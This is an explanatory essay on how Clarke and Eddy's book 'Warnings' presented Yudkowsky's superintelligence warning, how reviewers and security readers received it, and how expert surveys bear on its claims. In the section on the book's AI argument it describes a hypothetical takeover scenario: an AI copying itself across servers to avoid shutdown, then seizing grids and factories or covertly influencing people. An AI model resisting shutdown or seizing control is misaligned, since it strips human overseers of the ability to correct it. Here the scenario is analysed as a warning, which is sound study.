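# How Richard A. Clarke and R.P. Eddy's "Warnings" was received on superintelligence risk

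## What the book says about superintelligence

*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), by former White House national security officials Richard A. Clarke and R.P. Eddy, is about experts who foresee disasters but cannot get those in power to act. In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra true visions of the future but cursed her so that nobody would believe them. Clarke and Eddy use her name for an expert who correctly warns of a catastrophe, with evidence, and whom decision-makers ignore. Events had already proved half of their examples right when they wrote the book, while the rest were people making predictions about the future. One of these is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who has long argued that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, could wipe out humanity.

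### The authors and their cases

Clarke spent thirty years in government and coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Eddy was a director at the National Security Council in the late 1990s and later ran Ergo, a private intelligence firm. Clarke is best known for warning about al-Qaeda before the September 11 attacks. He told The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, that in January 2001, four days into the Bush administration, he sent it a memo asking for an urgent cabinet meeting about the group. The meeting took place on September 4, a week before the attacks.

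Clarke's experience of warning about al-Qaeda before 9/11 clearly shaped the book, whatever the motive for writing it. He and Eddy write that the administration's response mirrored the failures in their case studies. But in their opening chapter they deny that the book retells his story through other people, and attribute their interest to a fascination with how leaders make decisions. They add that others, including the CIA director George Tenet and the FBI agent John O'Neill, gave the same warning, and that none of them could predict the time, place or method.

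The idea for the book came from reading investigations of past disasters. Clarke told Big Think, an online video publisher, that these almost always turned up an expert who had predicted the disaster but whom other experts had disagreed with. The first half of the book covers seven such disasters: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of ISIS, the Fukushima nuclear accident, a mining disaster in West Virginia, Bernie Madoff's investment fraud and the 2008 financial crisis. The second half covers seven dangers that had not yet happened: pandemics, sea-level rise, nuclear winter, asteroid impact, artificial intelligence, the Internet of Things (the spread of networked devices into homes and industry) and genetic modification. Each chapter has a central figure, such as the climate scientist James Hansen for sea-level rise, the NASA scientist David Morrison for asteroids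 and Yudkowsky for AI.

Clarke and Eddy selected these seven dangers but do not rank them by probability or harm, and they say that they "will not endorse" the predictions. AI's inclusion is therefore not evidence that they thought it the most likely or the most harmful of the seven. They suggest only that, if readers find their scoring method useful, society might attend first to the dangers that score highest. Outside the book, they emphasized different worries. When asked for a hierarchy at an event that MIT News described in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke dwelt on sea-level rise. In an interview for InsideHook's *'Warnings' Delivered by New Book* (2017), Eddy named superintelligence as something that keeps him up at night.

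### The Cassandra Coefficient

In a chapter between the book's two halves, Clarke and Eddy identify features that recurred in the seven past cases and turn them into a checklist of 24 factors, the Cassandra Coefficient. The factors fall into four groups: the warning itself, the decision-makers who would have to respond, the person giving the warning, and that person's critics. Joshua Sinai explained in his review for The Washington Times (2017) that a reader assesses a warning by working through the factors in each group, then rating the group as a whole high, medium, low or absent.

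The factors in the first group make a warning hard to accept. Clarke and Eddy give most weight to "initial occurrence syndrome", the assumption that something which has never happened never will. When an American intelligence officer predicted the invasion of Kuwait, CIA colleagues objected that no Arab nation had ever invaded another. A second factor is outlandishness. Clarke told Big Think that people giggle when he asks them about asteroids, partly because they have seen films about them. A third is magnitude, since a danger that calls for enormous changes gives officials a reason to ignore it.

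Decision-makers may fail to act on a warning because nobody in particular has the job of responding ("diffusion of responsibility"), or because they arrive with plans and resent anything that would displace them ("agenda inertia"). They may also not understand the evidence, which the authors call "complexity mismatch". For example, Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, went to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times with formulas and charts showing that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Clarke said that Markopolos was talking to lawyers who didn't understand what he was showing them.

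Clarke considers the person giving the warning probably the most important of the four groups. A likely Cassandra is a recognized expert, works from data, and feels a personal duty to speak up. The person has typically never predicted a disaster before, a criterion meant to screen out people who predict a new one every year. An off-putting personality also counts in the person's favor. Clarke says that people become more strident when officials ignore or ridicule them, and that the past Cassandras all drew much the same complaints about their manner.

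The last group of factors concerns how critics argue, including whether they find fault with the data or dismiss the warning out of hand, and whether they have money at stake, like the experts whom tobacco companies paid. One factor is "scientific reticence", which the book defines as "a reluctance to make a judgment in the absence of perfect and complete data", as quoted by the blogger Miles Raymer in a 2017 Goodreads review. The main example is Hansen, who expects the seas to rise much faster than the UN's climate panel does. Clarke says other scientists told him and Eddy that Hansen was making leaps of faith, but never that his data were wrong.

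Clarke and Eddy acknowledge that the rating is a matter of judgment. Larry Garber (2017), reviewing *Warnings* for a National Defense University journal, reported that they are not proposing an algorithmic formula. (Clarke spoke more loosely on the podcast, where he called the Coefficient "our little formula" and gave it 22 boxes.) Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a blog post by the investor Peter McCluskey, shows how much room this leaves for judgment. He ran the Madoff case through all 24 factors and rated the warning low, the decision-makers moderate, the Cassandra high and the critics low. Based on these ratings, he would have given the warnings about Madoff somewhat low priority, although they were correct. McCluskey suspects that Clarke and Eddy would have marked some factors differently.

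Clarke and Eddy define the Coefficient as suggesting how likely it is that someone is a Cassandra "whose warning is likely accurate, but is at risk of being ignored". Many of the factors in the score bear only on the risk of being ignored. If responsibility for a danger is spread over ten agencies, a warning about it will probably go nowhere, but this is no reason to think the warning is true. The distinction matters a good deal for superintelligence, because the dispute is mostly about whether the danger will arise at all.

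### The National Warning Office

Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President to apply the checklist. They argue that senior officials are too busy to look for extra problems, and that governments usually set up an office for a danger only after somebody has discovered it. Clarke described the proposed office in *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article in his university's alumni magazine, The Penn Gazette. It would have a broad, "even intentionally vague" mandate to look across all departments for emerging threats. It would concentrate on possible disasters that no part of government was addressing, and leave out chronic problems such as obesity.

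In the book, Clarke and Eddy add that the team should be small and outside the intelligence community, though it could ask intelligence agencies to collect information. In the longer term, Clarke also wants the team to make government a place where qualified experts can dissent without suffering for it, and to train a few people from every cabinet agency to recognize "sentinel intelligence", the authors' term for an ability to notice danger before others do. As a precedent, he cites the Epidemic Intelligence Service, the "disease detectives" who look for new illnesses for the US Public Health Service. Once a warning had passed scrutiny, the possible responses would range from surveillance through hedging and mitigation to prevention.

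The book's first case study raises a doubt about this proposal. Charlie Allen, who foresaw the invasion of Kuwait, was already National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post that Clarke traces to the inquiry into Pearl Harbor. Allen sent the president a formal warning of war, but the White House ignored it. Clarke and Eddy write that a society must hear a warning, then believe it, then act on it. A warning office would plainly help a society hear warnings, but whether it would help with believing and acting on them depends on the president it reports to.

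### The argument about AI

Clarke and Eddy made their case about AI to a wider readership in a 2017 commentary for GeekWire, a technology news site. They begin with "weak" or narrow AI, programs that each do a limited job such as trading stocks or directing robots to stack boxes. They then describe machine learning, in which a program gets better at reaching a set goal without being told explicitly how. They think this capacity for self-improvement sets AI apart from every earlier invention because the improvements compound. A system that kept getting better at improving itself would overtake its makers and reach a level humans could not understand. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion. Clarke and Eddy leave open whether it would happen gradually or "within the first second of being turned on".

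Clarke and Eddy's argument depends on the step from existing machine learning to superintelligence, but they pass over it quickly. The machine-learning programs of 2017 adjusted their own numerical settings to fit data. The superintelligence they describe rewrites its source code and builds new robotic tools, and they do not explain how the first kind of improvement leads to the second. They quote the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, about how much would change if such a machine existed. They rely on the reader's sense that computers keep improving to explain how it would come about.

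The rest of the argument is Yudkowsky's, and the authors call it Darwinian. He argues that humans dominate the planet because they are its smartest species, and that once something smarter exists, humans would survive only at its whim. Such a system might begin by copying itself onto servers around the world so nobody could switch it off. It could then take over power grids, telecommunications and factories through the internet, or influence people without their knowledge. It would not have to hate anyone to do harm, and the authors quote Yudkowsky's line that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". When asked what was at stake, he said that everything was. The article also includes part of a 2011 radio interview in which the AI programmer Keefe Roedersheimer said that the reality would be much worse than *The Terminator*, since nobody would be left to organize a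 resistance.

Clarke and Eddy do not list their reasons for choosing Yudkowsky, but several features of their portrait match the checklist. They call him a "divisive figure", well known in academic circles and Silicon Valley for coining the term "friendly AI", and this fits the friction with others. He also fits on personal responsibility, since the problem is his life's only work and he is fairly sure that he will fail at it. He fits less well on evidence. Clarke told Big Think that Cassandras usually run the program that collects the data. Yudkowsky was reasoning about a machine that did not yet exist.

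Clarke and Eddy name Stephen Hawking (whom they wrongly call a Nobel laureate), Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk as sharing Yudkowsky's concern. They say people will "almost certainly" pursue superintelligence despite such warnings, because it promises so much. In terms of the book's three stages, the public had heard the warning but had not acted on it. Clarke partly blamed Hollywood. He said on the podcast that talk of dangerous AI makes people think of *The Terminator*, just as talk of rising seas makes them think of *Waterworld*.

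The AI chapter appears to include a score. Clarke and Eddy promise in their opening chapter to apply the framework to each contemporary case. Raymer describes a grid in the chapters on current dangers that rates the four groups low, moderate or high, with little explanation of how Clarke and Eddy reached the ratings. Raymer, Sinai, Garber and McCluskey do not say how AI was rated, and the GeekWire article gives no ratings.

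Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called friendly AI, is to build something like ethics into an AI from the start, so that it keeps its benign aims however much it rewrites itself. He argues that this work has to come first, because it will be too late to add safeguards once a system can broadly reprogram itself. He says nobody knows whether that is five, forty or sixty years away. He takes this uncertainty as a reason to start now, because by the time anyone does know, nothing can be done. Most people would instead wait for better information. McCluskey disputes the book's description of friendly AI as "checks and balances", and its figures for how many experts expect an intelligence explosion.

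Clarke and Eddy class "wait and see" as a form of satisficing, one of the decision-maker factors in the Coefficient. They define satisficing as a response that "addresses the issue but doesn't solve the actual problem". According to Garber's account of the book, further study counts as satisficing if the danger calls for more, so a government that only commissioned research on AI risk would qualify.

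Yudkowsky's warning is also hard to assess by the test Clarke recommends. On the podcast, Clarke proposed gathering experts to check a Cassandra's data, starting on mitigation if nobody could credibly fault them, and doing more as further data came in. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, the decisive data will arrive together with the disaster. Hansen made a similar complaint about sea-level rise, telling Clarke and Eddy that he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly to satisfy his critics. But Hansen could at least point to a warm period more than 115,000 years ago when the seas were five to nine meters higher, while Yudkowsky had no earlier case to cite.

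## Reviewers, security readers and the book's influence

Four professional reviewers of *Warnings* mentioned AI. Three gave it a sentence or less, and the fourth, Larry Garber, treated it mostly as a tool governments would use. None named Yudkowsky or explained how a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

### Three short reviews

The warmest of the four was Joshua Sinai, a senior analyst at the Virginia firm Kiernan Group Holdings, who called the book "essential reading" in The Washington Times on June 5, 2017. He mentioned only two of the seven future dangers, AI and the Internet of Things, near the end of his review. He summarized the AI chapter in one clause, saying that breakthroughs in AI, if not properly controlled, could pose humanity's "biggest existential threat", a phrase he credited to Elon Musk. Clarke and Eddy quote it too, but they treat Musk as a famous supporter of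 the warning and Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. Sinai's readers learned only that Musk was worried about AI, which was already well known.

Sinai disputed the book's account of Syria. Clarke and Eddy's Cassandra for the rise of ISIS is Robert Ford, a former US ambassador to Syria who wanted to arm the Free Syrian Army. Sinai objected that the situation was much more complicated than they presented it, because that force included substantial elements of the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood. He raised no comparable objection to the AI chapter, which he probably took on trust because he knew the subject less well.

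The review in Kirkus Reviews, a magazine that librarians and booksellers use to choose stock, mentions AI in half a sentence. The reviewer wrote mostly about past cases, above all Meredith Whitney, the stock analyst who downgraded Citigroup before the 2008 crash. Near the end, the reviewer listed "the growth of artificial intelligence" beside meteor strikes as a subject on which officials are ignoring experts. A reader could easily take that phrase to mean job losses or surveillance. The reviewer recommended the book to "policy wonks and would-be political analysts" and, less confidently, to general readers, but this is a guess about who would enjoy the book and doesn't show who read it.

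Harvey Freedenberg, an attorney who reviewed the book for the trade newsletter Shelf Awareness, gave AI the most prominent place. He opened by naming sea-level rise and "the hazards of powerful artificial intelligence" as two of the most serious risks facing the planet. He concluded that it was reasonable to hope some of the direst predictions would not come true, though he didn't say which. He still recommended the book to government and corporate leaders.

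The reviewers probably didn't leave out Yudkowsky as a judgment on him, since they also left out James Hansen and the other people behind the future warnings, and named only experts from the past cases. But the omission hurt the AI warning more than the one about sea level. Anyone who wanted to read more about rising seas knew where to look, while the argument about superintelligence was still closely tied to a few writers, and a reader who had never heard of them had little to search for.

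### Garber's review for the military

Garber's review appeared in December 2017 in PRISM, the journal of the National Defense University, which educates American officers and civilian officials. Garber read *Warnings* as an attempt to influence people who work on national security. He saw even the bright yellow cover and large bold title as evidence that Clarke and Eddy wanted to provoke a debate among senior policymakers. Most of his objections therefore concern what a government would need to do with the book.

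He was surprised that two former National Security Council officials offered no guide for weighing the new dangers they described against hostile states. He wrote that China, Iran, North Korea and Russia already left senior officials little time for pandemics and rising seas, much less for asteroids or new technology, and that money was also short. He argued that priorities depend in practice on who has power and what incentives they have, and that people tend to put ending extreme poverty ahead of preparing for an asteroid.

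This objection has some force against the AI chapter in particular. An official can at least estimate how many missiles North Korea has, but nobody could say when superintelligence would arrive or how likely it was to do harm. Clarke and Eddy do not help with the comparison, and they do not rank even their own seven dangers.

Garber also denied that these problems were neglected. He called them "perennial back-burner issues" and said that experts at NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the US Agency for International Development understood the threats and were working on responses, even though they were short of money and others belittled their knowledge. The work of these agencies clearly relates to asteroids, sea-level rise and pandemics, but none of them was responsible for AI.

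Garber did not remark on this gap, and since he was only giving examples, it doesn't prove that no agency was working on the problem. But his answer to Clarke and Eddy is much weaker for AI than for asteroids. They wanted their National Warning Office to look for dangers that no agency was responsible for.

He next complained that Clarke and Eddy propose one new White House unit but never ask whether the rest of the national security system needs rebuilding. He wrote that many of the new threats were dangerous in themselves and that adversaries could also use them against the United States. He wanted the people who set budgets, run operations and develop technology to work together, with more freedom in hiring and purchasing. He also thought the book gave "short shrift" to global governance. In his view, the world might need new norms for using AI, the internet and gene editing in war, peace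 and the gray periods between, and he wanted companies and civil society to help write them.

Clarke and Eddy write in their GeekWire commentary that there are numerous covert efforts around the world to create superintelligence, and that no supranational organization can track them all. They do not propose one, so Garber's complaint is fair. But his remedy, a norm about how states may use AI, assumes that somebody controls the AI. Yudkowsky's warning is about a system that nobody controls, and an agreement among its would-be users would do little about that danger unless it also limited what they built.

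Garber's last objection was to the book's reliance on people. In an age of AI and deep learning, he wrote, the faith that Clarke and Eddy place in the human Cassandra "at times, seems quaint". He expected "Cassandra machines" to take over some of the work, giving credible and timely warnings of failing infrastructure, natural disasters and health emergencies. This expectation is reasonable for frequent events, because a machine can learn from past cases, but less so for events that have never happened, which are the subject of about half of the book.

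He ended by listing "super-intelligent machines" among the advances that people expect to improve well-being, dignity and freedom, and added that humans must keep a leading role in making sure that values are still considered. He did not pass on Yudkowsky's warning, the subject of a chapter in the book, that such machines might kill everyone. Perhaps he disagreed with the chapter or wasn't thinking of it; he gave no argument either way. Of the four reviewers, he was writing most directly for the audience Clarke and Eddy wanted.

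### Did the book bring AI risk to security readers?

There is decent evidence that security and policy people came across *Warnings*. Reviews in PRISM and The Washington Times brought it to their attention. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, endorsed it, as did Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense, whose praise the bookseller Fishpond reprints. On Barnes & Noble, the publisher advertises the 2018 paperback as a Publishers Weekly bestseller "From President Bill Clinton's recommended reading list".

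The endorsements concern the book as a whole, and AI takes up one of its seventeen chapters. Panetta praised it as a book about recognizing warnings in a dangerous world. Lawrence Wright, who wrote a well-known history of al-Qaeda, liked the attempt to separate "the true prophets from the fantasists". Neither mentioned AI. Bill Clinton's recommendation, as the publisher quotes it, gives no reason. Someone who read the book because of these endorsements might have remembered the chapters on Madoff or Hurricane Katrina rather than the one on AI.

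The publicity did not emphasize AI either. On launch day Clarke was the guest on the public radio program On Point, and Yellin (2017), in *Cautioning Against Catastrophe*, introduced the hour as one about threats "from cyberattacks to climate change". The next day InsideHook opened its feature with nuclear winter, although Eddy had brought up superintelligence in the interview. He and Clarke wrote a whole article on superintelligence, but it was for GeekWire, whose readers follow the technology industry and were more likely than most officials to have encountered the idea already.

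Some of the book's security readers worked in computer security, which is a different field from national security. A blogger for IBM recommended *Warnings* to chief information security officers, the executives who protect a company's networks, and expected them to enjoy its many references to IT and security. The blogger suggested that they share it with their company's leaders. For these readers the chapter on the Internet of Things was closer to their daily work than the one on superintelligence. (Clarke had a foot in this world too. When the GeekWire article came out he was advising Versive, a Seattle company that used AI for cybersecurity.)

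The best-documented use of the book by a politician is Hillary Clinton's, and she applied its main idea, the ignored warning, to Russia. In 2017, David Remnick of The New Yorker interviewed her about *What Happened*, her memoir of the 2016 election, and asked whether the Obama administration had been too soft on Russian interference. According to the Washington Free Beacon, she replied that Clarke had "written a book about Cassandras", and that a "collective Cassandra", which included her own campaign, had warned that the Russians were in the electoral system. She said the press thought they were exaggerating.

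Clinton also worried about AI, but she attributed her concern to other people. In *What Happened* (2017) she writes that Musk, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking have warned that AI could one day pose an existential security threat. She says she came home more alarmed from each campaign visit to Silicon Valley, and that her staff lived in fear that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at an Iowa town hall. Manning's *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'* quotes the memoir's explanation that these concerns came from "a series of alarming conversations with leading technologists". The campaign ended in November 2016, six months before *Warnings* came out, so the book cannot have prompted her concern.

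*Warnings* might still have affected how Clinton talked about AI. On November 22, 2017, she told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that Gates, Musk and Hawking were "sounding an alarm that we're not hearing", according to Becker's Hospital Review. *Warnings* is about alarms that nobody hears, and Clarke and Eddy list the same three men in their argument about AI. This is the best hint of the book's influence in anything Clinton said about AI, but it is weak, because she had already mentioned all three men in her memoir and they were the usual names to cite. None of the three outlets that covered the interview (Becker's, Inverse and Business Insider) mentions Clarke in connection with it.

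Most of the dangers she described to Hewitt also differed from Yudkowsky's. She asked what would happen to millions of truck drivers, delivery workers and cab drivers once cars drove themselves. She worried that connected devices would record everything people said and wrote, and that someone could then manipulate it against them. Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence is not our friend* also reports her complaint that technology companies had given political operatives channels for "weaponizing information". She said that as president she would have set up a "blue ribbon commission", a temporary panel of experts, to work out an American policy on AI. Brown's *Hillary Clinton Reveals How She Would Have Tackled the A.I. Era* compares this to the panels that investigated the Kennedy assassination and the Iraq war. Clarke and Eddy instead wanted a permanent office that would look for dangers.

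*Warnings* reached some of the readers Clarke and Eddy wanted, but there is very little sign that those readers took the AI warning from it. McCluskey discussed the AI chapter in his review at Bayesian Investor, but he is not a security official.

### Clarke and Eddy on AI since 2017

Among security officials, the AI chapter most plainly connected Yudkowsky with Eddy, who co-wrote it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like existing methods would kill everyone. Eddy's endorsement appears on the book's website, on a page titled *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "This is our warning. Read today. Circulate tomorrow. Demand the guardrails." In 2017 he and Clarke had refused to endorse any of the predictions in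 *Warnings* and had left open whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra. Eddy was now telling people to act, but he did not quite adopt Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, since he added that he would "keep betting on humanity".

The website lists Eddy under "National Security" and identifies him by his time at the National Security Council, without mentioning *Warnings*. The other former officials under that heading differ considerably in how much they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the Council, finds their case that advanced AI would annihilate humanity compelling and calls for governments to act together. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, says the issue demands attention but that readers need not accept the book's prediction or remedies. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of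 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction. He allows that his doubt may be a failure of imagination, and wants people to seriously consider the book's proposals for guardrails.

Eight years of rapid progress in AI is a much simpler explanation for this group's interest than the influence of *Warnings*. None of them mentions *Warnings*, and Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's AI center, hardly needed Clarke and Eddy to introduce him to the subject.

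By then security readers were getting Yudkowsky's argument first-hand. In December 2025 Lawfare, which covers national security law, published a full review of the new book by Jakub Kraus. As its title indicates, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) assessed the argument itself, whereas Sinai in 2017 had covered the same subject in a clause and a quotation from Musk.

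Clarke is not among the endorsers on the website, but he has continued to discuss AI publicly. He was a guest on KCRW's *Artificial Intelligence and your life in the future*, a radio program about *The Big Nine*, Amy Webb's book on the largest technology companies. Webb warned of a "steady erosion of humanity", and the producers billed Clarke as adding perspective on America's lack of long-range planning, which is close to the argument for a National Warning Office. In May 2024 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released *Fireside Chat with Richard Clarke*, on what AI means for national security. According to a biography from The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, his most recent book is about artificial intelligence.

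Clarke's associates have also changed how they describe *Warnings*. His biography at Paladin Capital Group, an investment firm, calls it a book about AI, sea-level rise, genetic engineering and the Internet of Things. AI comes first, as it does among the book's chapters on current dangers, and pandemics, nuclear winter and asteroids are no longer listed. None of this shows that Clarke has come to share Yudkowsky's view, since someone can discuss planning, national security and the power of technology companies at length without believing that AI might end humanity.

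### AI warnings in 2026

By autumn 2026 the warning had become a central political issue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading AI companies, arguing that rapid advances now posed an existential threat to society. President Trump rejected the calls for more oversight, as PBS News reported in *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly advancing technology* (2026). An Associated Press article that PBS carried, *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026), described new warnings from inside the industry that had revived an old debate over whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. On November 30 the UK Prime Minister's Office published a statement in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

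There is no evidence so far that any of this came from *Warnings*. Officials seldom explain where they got an idea, and a citation in a government paper would be easy to miss, so the book may have had readers whose influence went unrecorded. But the people raising the alarm in 2026 included the head of a company that builds the technology, who could get the government's attention without the help of former White House officials like Clarke and Eddy.

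## Criticism of the AI chapter and of the Cassandra method

Peter McCluskey made the most detailed criticism of the AI chapter in a review he posted at Bayesian Investor in January 2018. He knew the subject better than the professional reviewers did, and he writes for LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, where people have debated AI risk for years. He doesn't always agree with Yudkowsky, though. When he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book at Bayesian Investor, he called its first part essential reading for anyone not at least mildly worried about AI, but he thought they were too confident in dismissing some safety strategies.

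Other people close to AI safety seem to have said very little about *Warnings*. Searches of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum turn up no posts about it, and though they could have missed a post, they would probably not have missed a lively debate. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the book one line in its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which notes that two counterterrorism experts "profile Yudkowsky" but offers no opinion of the profile. A MIRI newsletter from autumn 2017 reported that Hillary Clinton and Vladimir Putin were worried about AI, but did not mention the book.

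McCluskey wrote that the book does "a fairly good job" of portraying Yudkowsky's concerns, and that its two mistakes on the subject were less embarrassing than those in a typical layman's summary. He was more critical of the book as a whole, which he found entertaining but short on information. He thought Clarke and Eddy were better than average at choosing warnings to investigate but had not managed to explain how they did it.

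### What experts expected

Clarke and Eddy write that nearly every computer scientist and neuroscientist with expertise in the field believes an intelligence explosion will happen within seventy years, and that most predict it by 2040. McCluskey replied that fewer than half predict one. He suspected that Clarke and Eddy had confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI, and said that experts had more doubts about even human-level AI than the book claims. He cited no source, but surveys from the time support him.

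The two forecasts are easy to confuse. Someone can expect machines to match people at most jobs by 2050 but to improve slowly afterwards, because experiments take time and computers cost money.

The 2040 date probably comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 replies. They asked by what year there would be an even chance of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and the median answer was 2040. So about half of the respondents gave human-level AI at least an even chance by then, which is a much weaker claim than the one in *Warnings*.

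Even that date depended on who replied. The largest group, 72 people who had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, gave a median of 2040. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The other three groups, one of them made up of highly cited AI researchers, gave medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050.

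Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once human-level AI existed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years and 75% within thirty. The highly cited researchers gave 5% and 50%. It is debatable whether a thirty-year rise counts as an intelligence explosion, but few of the respondents were predicting a sudden one.

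In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) provided a more direct test. They surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 and asked how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of the respondents, 29% rated it likely or quite likely, 21% about even, and 50% unlikely or quite unlikely. The paper appeared in the same month as *Warnings*, so Clarke and Eddy could not have used it. McCluskey could have, since MIRI's *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) listed it first among the institute's research updates.

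Opinion on this question changed little over the next seven years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer was again an even chance. They concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but considered it a substantial possibility.

More recent evidence is less comparable. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The sample was small, and some researchers were included because they had published on the subject. In spring 2026,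 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it arrives this century, but that question did not cover an intelligence explosion.

McCluskey's correction is about what experts believed, and experts can be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late 2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

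Clarke and Eddy did not need the exaggeration. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example, and 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks. A 5% chance of something like extinction is a good enough reason to include AI in a book about neglected dangers. The exaggerated claim also fits awkwardly with the book's main idea. If nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion, they would agree with Yudkowsky on the most disputed step of his argument, and he would look much less like a Cassandra.

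### "Checks and balances"

The other mistake concerns Yudkowsky's remedy, which Clarke and Eddy describe as "a system of checks and balances" that would keep the growth of advanced AI auditable and controllable. McCluskey thought they had borrowed this idea from politics without considering it carefully enough. Checks and balances work in a constitution because courts, legislatures and presidents are strong enough to block one another. Yudkowsky expects a single AI to improve so quickly that nobody, including any other AI, will be strong enough to block it. McCluskey compared the plan to mice trying to control humans by arranging checks and balances among the humans.

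Other writers propose a similar remedy. McCluskey mentions J. Storrs Hall's *Beyond AI*, but notes that Hall's reasoning depends on rejecting Yudkowsky's claim that an intelligence explosion would let one AI take over the world. Clarke and Eddy combine Yudkowsky's scenario with a remedy that makes sense only if the scenario is wrong.

Yudkowsky's own statements support McCluskey. He told Clarke and Eddy that once an AI begins to look smarter than people, far more capable systems are "not very far away", which would leave an auditor very little time. A machine with good enough goals would also not need anyone to restrain it. Clarke and Eddy describe friendly AI better in their GeekWire article one sentence after the reference to checks and balances, where they write that the AI would behave as intended "even in the absence of immediate human supervision".

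By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued that nobody knew how to build such a machine. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes their view that superintelligence does not exist yet and "its creation can still be prevented". They want governments to act before there is anything to audit. An official who picked up the phrase "checks and balances" from *Warnings* would have pictured inspectors and reporting rules, which governments already know how to set up, and would have thought the problem much easier than Yudkowsky does.

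### The evidence in the GeekWire article

The GeekWire article has other weaknesses that none of the reviewers raised. Clarke and Eddy wrongly credit Stephen Hawking with a Nobel Prize, a small error that lends weight to his opinion on AI, which was not his field. They report that Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos share the concern but give neither man's reasons. They quote two alarming phrases from Elon Musk but no argument, and they give no argument for Keefe Roedersheimer's remark that the reality would be much worse than *The Terminator*.

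Clarke and Eddy also quote nobody who disagrees with Yudkowsky. They call him divisive but do not say who his critics are or what they object to. This is a serious gap by the book's own standards, because one of the four groups of factors in the Cassandra Coefficient concerns the critics, and readers cannot rate critics the chapter does not describe.

Half of the researchers surveyed in 2016, before *Warnings* came out, doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion. After the book came out, the AI researcher François Chollet also argued against such an explosion. Field and colleagues summarize his argument as saying that basic constraints or diminishing returns would stop self-improving AI from quickly advancing beyond human control. MIRI's January 2018 newsletter links to Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet directly above its line about *Warnings*.

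### Does Yudkowsky fit the criteria?

Two of the factors in the Coefficient are whether the person giving the warning is a proven technical expert and whether the warning rests on data. Yudkowsky has worked on AI since he was very young. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that he published the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998, and that between 2000 and 2003 he came to realize that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Transformer, a publication about AI, says he set out to build artificial general intelligence and changed course when he saw how hard it would be to control. He had badly wanted the project to succeed, so his turning against it counts in his favor.

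But a "proven" expert needs more than long involvement. In the GeekWire article, Clarke and Eddy compare him with the people who foresaw the *Challenger* disaster. Those people were responsible for the seals that failed. Nobody had built a superintelligence in 2017, so nobody could be a proven expert on one. The closest expertise was in machine learning, and experts in that field were divided.

Yudkowsky does worse on data. According to MIT News, Clarke said that Cassandras repeatedly describe giving their data to other experts and saying "prove me wrong". Yudkowsky offers a chain of reasoning instead. Ethics Unwrapped complains that he and Soares "frequently resort to fairy tales, parables, and science fiction", though it adds that they are writing about something that may never happen, or may happen in ways nobody can foresee. Other experts can still go through an argument step by step,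 but those who did so in the 2016 survey reached different judgments about how plausible it was, which is not the result Clarke describes.

A strict reading of the data criterion would therefore exclude Yudkowsky. Clarke and Eddy could reasonably relax it for warnings about inventions that do not exist yet, but doing so would weaken one of their main defenses against cranks.

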